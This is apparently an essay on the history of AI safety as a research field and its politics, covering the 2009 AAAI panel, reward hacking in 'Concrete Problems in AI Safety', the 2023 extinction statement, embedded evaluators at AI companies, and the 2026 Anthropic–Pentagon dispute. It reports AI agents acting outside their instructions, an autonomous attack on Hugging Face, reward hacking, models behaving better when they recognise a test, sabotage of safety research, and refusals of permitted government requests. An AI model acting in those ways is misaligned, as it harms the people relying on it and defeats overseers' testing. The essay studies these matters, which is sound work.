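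The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the two situations differed because the biologists had recently halted some of their research, while AI researchers found their progress somewhat disappointing. This contrast was the closest the chairs came to explaining the panel's confidence. Disappointing progress was a reason to expect plenty of time, but it did not show that people could control a very capable system.

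At IJCAI in July 2009, six of the panellists had an hour to present highlights of the study (IJCAI, 2009). In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that long-running project on AI's effects to the panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

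### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had not changed his mind, despite warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no realistic path from current work to such dangers. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he compared worry about killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Stanford GSB (2017), the university's business school, reported that he repeated the comparison that year, adding that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years and that hype about evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

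Ng spoke for people who shipped products and so excluded Musk and Hawking, which was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. His comparison with overpopulation on Mars, though, was about timing, since that is a real possibility that nobody can usefully work on yet. Someone could therefore answer him by showing either that the danger was nearer than he thought or that useful work could start early. He also tied the danger to sentience, but a program could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything.

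Both answers have since become stronger. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and details of the attack shook the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The attack came nowhere near causing human extinction, but it resulted from the kind of work Ng thought would not lead to danger.

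### The worry restated as accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to show that useful work could begin at once. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps an informal one, and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They thought invoking superintelligence led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They illustrated their five research problems with an office cleaning robot.

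| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The stated goal leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward without doing the job | Disable its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking every action costs too much | Throw out a lost phone with the sweet wrappers |
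| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions it did not train on | Use office methods on a factory floor |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned a vague fear about side effects into a research question. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but could not list everything else it should leave alone. One general remedy is to subtract from the robot's reward a penalty proportional to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *s*ᵢ, and the starting state, *s*₀. But a robot trained this way would try to stop all change, including change that people made. The designer could instead compare the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but doing nothing is not always safe, since a robot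 carrying a heavy box may do harm if it suddenly stops.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for gaining influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. But empowerment counts the precision of control and ignores the size of the effect. A button that can cut the power to a million homes gives a robot a single yes-or-no choice, worth one bit, so the robot would hardly be penalised for having it. This left an unsolved problem that a graduate student could run experiments on, which Bostrom's argument had not provided.

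*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) expressed strong support for work on privacy, fairness, security and economics, but treated accidents as a different class of problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tested that division by matching three of the earlier paper's accident categories with real cases, to find difficulties that the existing frameworks handled badly. The 2016 scheme sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it is less useful when the designers did what they intended and a hospital or police force used the product badly.

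Restating AI safety as a technical subject got it into the field's venues. By 2021 it had no conference of its own, but workshops and panels on safety were a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021).

### Fearing failure and fearing success

SDI's critics said the system would not work. Parnas would have welcomed a shield that did, and every improvement in software engineering weakened his objection a little. Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, fear systems that work very well. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward function in a dangerous way, so progress in AI can make this problem worse.

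In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith illustrated the problem with an imaginary program that met its specification by factoring 14 into 1 and 14. A program that searches more cleverly finds more answers of this kind. It follows its instructions reliably, and the danger comes from the gap between those instructions and what people wanted.

The concern therefore fits neither kind of objection neatly. A researcher who expects engineers to close the gap in time has a reliability objection. Another may think nobody should build such systems until engineers have closed it, which is a conditional purpose objection. A third may oppose even controllable systems, perhaps because they would concentrate power. All three can attend the same workshop on reward hacking and might write similar papers.

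This also changed the relationship between critics and sponsors. In 1984, McDermott worried that AI would fail and embarrass the people who paid for it. A company that sells AI loses less by agreeing that its systems may become dangerously capable than by agreeing that they may fail, since a warning about capability implies that the systems are good.

### The 2023 statement and its critics

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who had led the 2016 paper and now ran Anthropic. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of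 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people could find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a discussion site, expressed hope of bringing such risks into the range of acceptable opinion and noted that no Meta executive had signed.

The Star Wars pledge committed its signers to refuse money and gave reasons. The 2023 sentence did neither, so a company head and a critic of companies could both sign it, and readers had no argument to examine.

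People had been dismissing extinction as science fiction since before 2009, and Ng was the best known of them. His complaint that the alarm came from people unfamiliar with the technology did not apply to Hinton and Bengio. But signatures are only evidence of what experts believe, and Ng could reasonably have asked for a realistic path to extinction. The incidents of 2026 are a better reply. Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* that, from late August, cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two.

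Timnit Gebru, who had co-written a study of bias in commercial face-analysis software, held that the safety movement did harm by setting the wrong priorities. Her *Wired* essay was titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give very high priority to preventing extinction. Roytburg and Miller cite Gebru for what they call the distraction argument, that concern about unlikely future catastrophes draws talent, money and attention away from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people.

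Roytburg and Miller reply that the two kinds of work depend on each other. Methods for seeing inside a neural network, for example, could help an auditor looking for racial bias. Their counts also give some evidence against the charge. At the conferences they studied, 2,959 papers dealt only with ethics and 2,874 only with safety, so the ethics research had not disappeared. But there might have been more of it without the safety work, and the counts leave out money and press coverage.

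Others saw the influence of large companies. Burrell and Metcalf wrote in the introduction to a journal issue that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appeared to limit what authors could say in mainstream computer science, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reported. Thompson had written much the same about the Pentagon in 1986. The usual answer is that a claim can be true even if it serves someone's interests, and that many of the 2023 signatories were academics. This is sound regarding the risk itself, but it doesn't address the complaint about publications, which concerns questions that authors avoid and that therefore can't be found by counting published papers.

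### Studies of the safety community

The best-known study of the community itself, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), appeared in the same journal issue. Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways the community's members create and share ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. For example, a student might join a reading group, take advice from the forums, get a job building language models, and still read safety papers on the same forums.

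Ahmed and colleagues also reported that in 2022 the Future Fund, a charity connected to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave grants to many of the organisations and people who spread these ideas. FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the researchers found the community "still going strong".

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that if a small community relies heavily on trust and reputation and has a large influence on policy, outsiders need a way to check its claims. The paper's proposed code of conduct would require researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems.

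Ahmed and colleagues studied only one community, in depth, so their study cannot show whether safety researchers are more closed than anyone else. Interviews suggest that they do at least disagree among themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 safety experts a standard list of questions about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. But McLean met more opposition to it than expected, and judged the field more divided than outsiders might think. The sample was small and drawn entirely from AI safety, so it cannot show what AI researchers in general believe.

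Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the community turned inwards partly because academics long dismissed its subject as fringe. Its members built their own institutions, and in doing so gave up some of the strengths of academic research along with its faults.

### How many papers, and how separate

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between research on AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, five on language technology, and three on ethics or security. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check each match. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 609 used terms from both lists. Papers on safety alone made up 2.8 per cent of the collection, or 3.4 per cent with the mixed papers. Papers from the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS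 and ICML were not yet available, so the share is probably out of date.

Roytburg and Miller's main finding was that 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place inside one camp, compared with about half if researchers in the two camps had chosen partners at random. Safety researchers kept to their own camp only slightly more than ethics researchers did, with 73.5 per cent of their collaborations inside it against 68.2 per cent.

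However, the 83 per cent figure seems to leave out authors who work on both subjects, who made up 51 per cent of everyone with at least two papers and were the most likely to connect the camps. Hypothetical counts of 100 collaborations across the divide, 277 within safety and 214 within ethics reproduce all three percentages without any collaborations involving these authors. The divide is real among specialists, but many researchers work on both sides of it.

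Whether Roytburg and Miller's two camps work on different subjects depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. On the simple view, a paper about biased face recognition is a safety paper, and the two camps work on the same subject.

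Governments have changed their terms too. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still works on loss of control under its new name. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations that test whether a model working inside an AI company would undermine the safety research it is helping with.

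### Testing, and evaluators inside the companies

Such simulations are another difference from SDI, which nobody could test without a nuclear war. Anyone with access to an AI model can run identical copies of it thousands of times.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something seriously wrong with probability *p* = 1 in 10,000 on each task. If testers try *n* tasks, the probability that they see nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 tasks it is 90 per cent, so they would probably miss the fault. With 30,000 it falls to 5 per cent. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would go wrong about 100 times a day. Testers can choose a large *n*, which SDI's builders could not do.

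The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and a model that behaved better when it did so would pass any number of tests. Parnas faced an enemy who would study the software before choosing an attack, but here the system under test may itself mislead the tester. In May 2026 Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, explained that the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. It also described models' awareness of being tested as a challenge.

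That September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) added that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a new model internally and depend on how the company monitors it, so evaluators would have to work inside the company to see them.

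Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, now had "employee-like access" to its work. According to Syzov, the team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

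A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quoted the terms for the other two.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
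|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
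| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach Apollo's team, but the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.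 Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it broke Altman's promise. He compared Goodfire's part to contract work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, attacked the stronger arrangement a month before it began. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom shared its research centre. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties could not legally audit a client, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. The second point is more serious, because better disclosure can help with social ties, but only a law could stop a company from ending the arrangement. But METR's access had already produced something outsiders could use against the company. According to NPR, its November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led people in the field to call for new regulation.

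### The lawsuit over slowing down

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators and urged the whole industry to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

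The plaintiffs treat the pace of improvement as part of what a subscriber buys. If rival firms agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, just as they would if the firms agreed to raise prices. The complaint traces the coordination to July, when senior employees of several companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The plaintiffs do not object to one company slowing down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they accept companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

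As the employees' July statement shows, the first alternative is flawed because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, and the danger remains. Regulation would avoid both problems, and Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated the companies' talks or at least enabled them.

Nobody in the case seems to regard loss of control as science fiction. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies governed its safety. The Star Wars boycotters had also agreed to hold back work, but they did not deprive any paying customer of a product.

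### How the case fits the five expectations

At the conferences, objections about reliability again fared better than objections about purpose. AAAI's panel wanted research on verifying complex systems but not a warning about catastrophe, and the workshops took up the worry about accidents. The argument that companies should slow down has continued in essays, public statements and a court. It has had more success there than any objection to the purpose of military computing, since the heads of four companies have endorsed it, though their endorsement will mean little unless one of them slows down.

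As in the 1980s, opponents generally disputed the content of the concern without first denying that it was technical. Ng and the AAAI panel both judged on technical grounds that the danger was remote or unlikely. Even the panel, which spoke for a professional association, asked for the concern to be put in another form instead of rejecting it as an improper subject.

Some of the loudest warnings about AI now come from its sponsors, so the idea that a sponsor's uses count as technical while objections count as political needs adjusting. Ethics research is now more likely to be called political. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to build into a model. OpenAI's terms for its assessors follow the older pattern more closely. The assessors ask whether models misbehave and whether monitors catch it, but none is assigned to ask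 whether OpenAI should train the next model.

Safety researchers, then ignored by academics, built most of their separate forums themselves, and they later gained a place at the main conferences too. In the 1980s, by contrast, ACM created RISKS for a discussion it did not want its Council to settle. The embedded evaluators are another separate group, though they work much closer to the engineers than RISKS readers did.

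The expectation that critics' organisations shrink when money or fear runs out has been tested only for money, because the fear has grown. The AI safety community lost FTX's funding in 2022 and survived much better than CPSR did after losing its foundation funding. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

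## Military AI contracts since 2015

In 1985 John McCarthy decided not to discuss SDI in his IJCAI lecture. At IJCAI 2015 in Buenos Aires, on 28 July, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh announced an open letter at a press conference (Tegmark 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had helped to write and circulate the letter. The signers called a military AI arms race a bad idea and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

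More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by the next day. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 2,981 such researchers and 17,190 other people. Fourteen signers were current or past presidents of bodies such as AAAI and IJCAI. Portside's reprint, *Autonomous Weapons*, lists three past presidents of AAAI: Nils Nilsson, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter and named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signers.

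So leading members of the field were willing to take a side in public. But Russell and Walsh used a press conference, as McCarthy had, and there is no sign that IJCAI's trustees adopted the letter. The association could host the announcement without deciding whether a weapons ban was within its remit.

The letter's signers objected mainly to the technology's purpose, though the word "offensive" narrowed their objection and would probably have exempted SDI. They asked governments to act but, unlike those who signed the SDI pledge, promised nothing themselves.

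Governments did not agree on a ban. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, found no binding standards for how countries design, test or deploy military AI. They listed AI-assisted weapons and targeting systems already in service in Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, Israel and elsewhere.

### Google, from Project Maven to classified work

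Google's employees influenced the company's decision on one contract, for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. In spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the company's part in the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project without Google, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Maven among the American systems in use.

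Google later removed the language about weapons from its principles, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied its Gemini model to three million Pentagon staff.

In April 2026 Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported on 27 April that more than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, had asked Pichai to refuse. They argued that Google could not monitor its model on a network cut off from the outside, and so could not check whether promises about weapons or surveillance were kept.

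Google signed anyway. By 28 April Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, had written publicly that he felt ashamed of his job, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. On 1 May the Pentagon, which by then called itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies (Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection).

*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, gives the main terms of Google's contract. The Pentagon may use the models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The condition makes this much weaker than a ban, because the military may decide for itself what oversight is appropriate. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto any use and little knowledge of how the Pentagon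 deployed its models. He resigned in October, as did Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. Google replied that it reviewed all such contracts under its AI principles and did not tolerate retaliation against staff who raised concerns.

By early May about 1,000 people had signed the employees' letter, far fewer than in 2018. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that Google had learned from Maven, closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that employees now found it harder to organise.

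### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had already turned down terms like those Google accepted, although it was willing to do military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains a detailed history of what followed.

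In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions, and by January 2026 its military terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It insisted on keeping two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allowed monitoring on a scale that lawmakers had not foreseen. This was largely an objection to purpose, like CPSR's objection to the FBI's tracking facility in 1989. Amodei said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise and offered to help it move to another supplier.

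Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with it. Its formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. The government had never before applied that label to an American company, according to an earlier order by the Northern District of California (2026).

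### Two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished the company for criticising it. She also found that the law Hegseth had cited in that case did not apply to Anthropic. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, the official whose memorandum had called Anthropic hostile wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

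The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handles challenges under a broader 2018 law, in which Congress defined the risk as coming from "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trained restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas accepted that the company had noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because the military would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train.

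The judges also saw the facts differently. One refusal that Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. Katsas gave weight to a dispute over Claude's part in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

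On free speech, Lin relied on the timing and on Hegseth's posts about "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the timing, in the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing any military business, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the contract term. Timing is weak evidence for either view, because Amodei refused the term in a public statement, so the refusal and the criticism happened at the same time.

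| | California court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary | Any person, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond before the penalty | Anthropic should have had one | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Set aside the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |

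Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both stand, since Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

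### The case for the Pentagon and its suppliers

The Pentagon argues that a commander who depends on a program during a fight has to know that it will do what he orders, and that he cannot know this if the supplier has trained its own moral limits into the program and may add others in the next version. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the military call them in real time to ask for an exception.

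Another argument is that voters elect the president and Congress to decide how the country fights and what surveillance is legal, and nobody elected Amodei. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress can change it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

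The companies that signed can also argue that the armed forces will buy AI from someone, and that a careful supplier is better than a careless one. Martin Moore had made a similar point about the engineers who might build SDI. Google's contract at least mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons, so its managers can cite it if they object.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to use another supplier, and Lin agreed that it could. They also partly support keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, where a refusal could disable someone else's system. They do not justify Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. If a supplier risks the label by refusing a term, other suppliers have less power to insist on limits, which weakens the argument for working with the Pentagon to influence it from the inside.

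In 1985, Parnas told the Pentagon that it could not trust its own software. In this dispute, it was the Pentagon that said it could not trust a supplier's software, partly because the supplier objected to two of the software's possible uses.

### Who objects and who decides

Employees and one large company now raise the same objections about the purpose of the work that CPSR and university scientists raised in the 1980s. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and a group of Catholic moral theologians also filed one. In California, 38 people who worked in AI warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Thompson had blamed military grants for a similar silence.

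The judges decided only whether the government had followed procurement law and respected free speech. They left the choice of weapons, including whether a machine should choose whom to kill, to the executive and Congress. Google's managers did decide that question, and the employees who disagreed could only protest or leave.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who later resigned, attended a conference on safe and ethical AI while the Pentagon was putting pressure on Anthropic. By his account, the conference stayed out of the matter, which disappointed him. In his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts trying to rally prominent researchers and speaking to Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had announced the 2015 letter. One heading in the essay renames the organisers the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI".

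### Papers on military AI at technical conferences

Technical conferences publish arguments about military AI. In 2024 ICML opened a refereed track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. That year it published a paper by Simmons-Edler, Badman and two colleagues, which argued that AI-powered weapons could destabilise relations between countries and threaten the openness of AI research. Also in 2024, ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency published a study of how language models might escalate military and diplomatic crises.

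In a 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, including a researcher at the US Army War College, proposed extra oversight for any system that meets two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places, and it must help to decide on the use of force with some autonomy. The second condition covers software that only advises a commander, because people under time pressure often defer to such advice.

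They wanted governments to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, even under human supervision, and from commanding human soldiers. Their reasons were mostly about reliability, though the bans look like objections to purpose. They argued that the systems are opaque, behave unpredictably and inspire too much trust. For other weapons they preferred international testing standards "anchored in technical performance rather than philosophical abstraction", which they distinguished from the blanket ban that humanitarian groups want.

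They also appealed to AI researchers' own interests. Governments that see civilian AI as a military asset may restrict publication and travel, and under the Geneva Conventions a university laboratory could become a lawful target if its models contributed to weapons. They therefore asked universities and companies to disclose military funding and keep civilian research separate, and noted that many institutions had quietly dropped such commitments.

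A critic of military AI can now publish a refereed paper at a leading conference, an opportunity that AAAI's invited workshop on battle management did not offer in 1987. ICML begins the titles of such papers with "Position", a label much like the one on Thompson's 1986 article.
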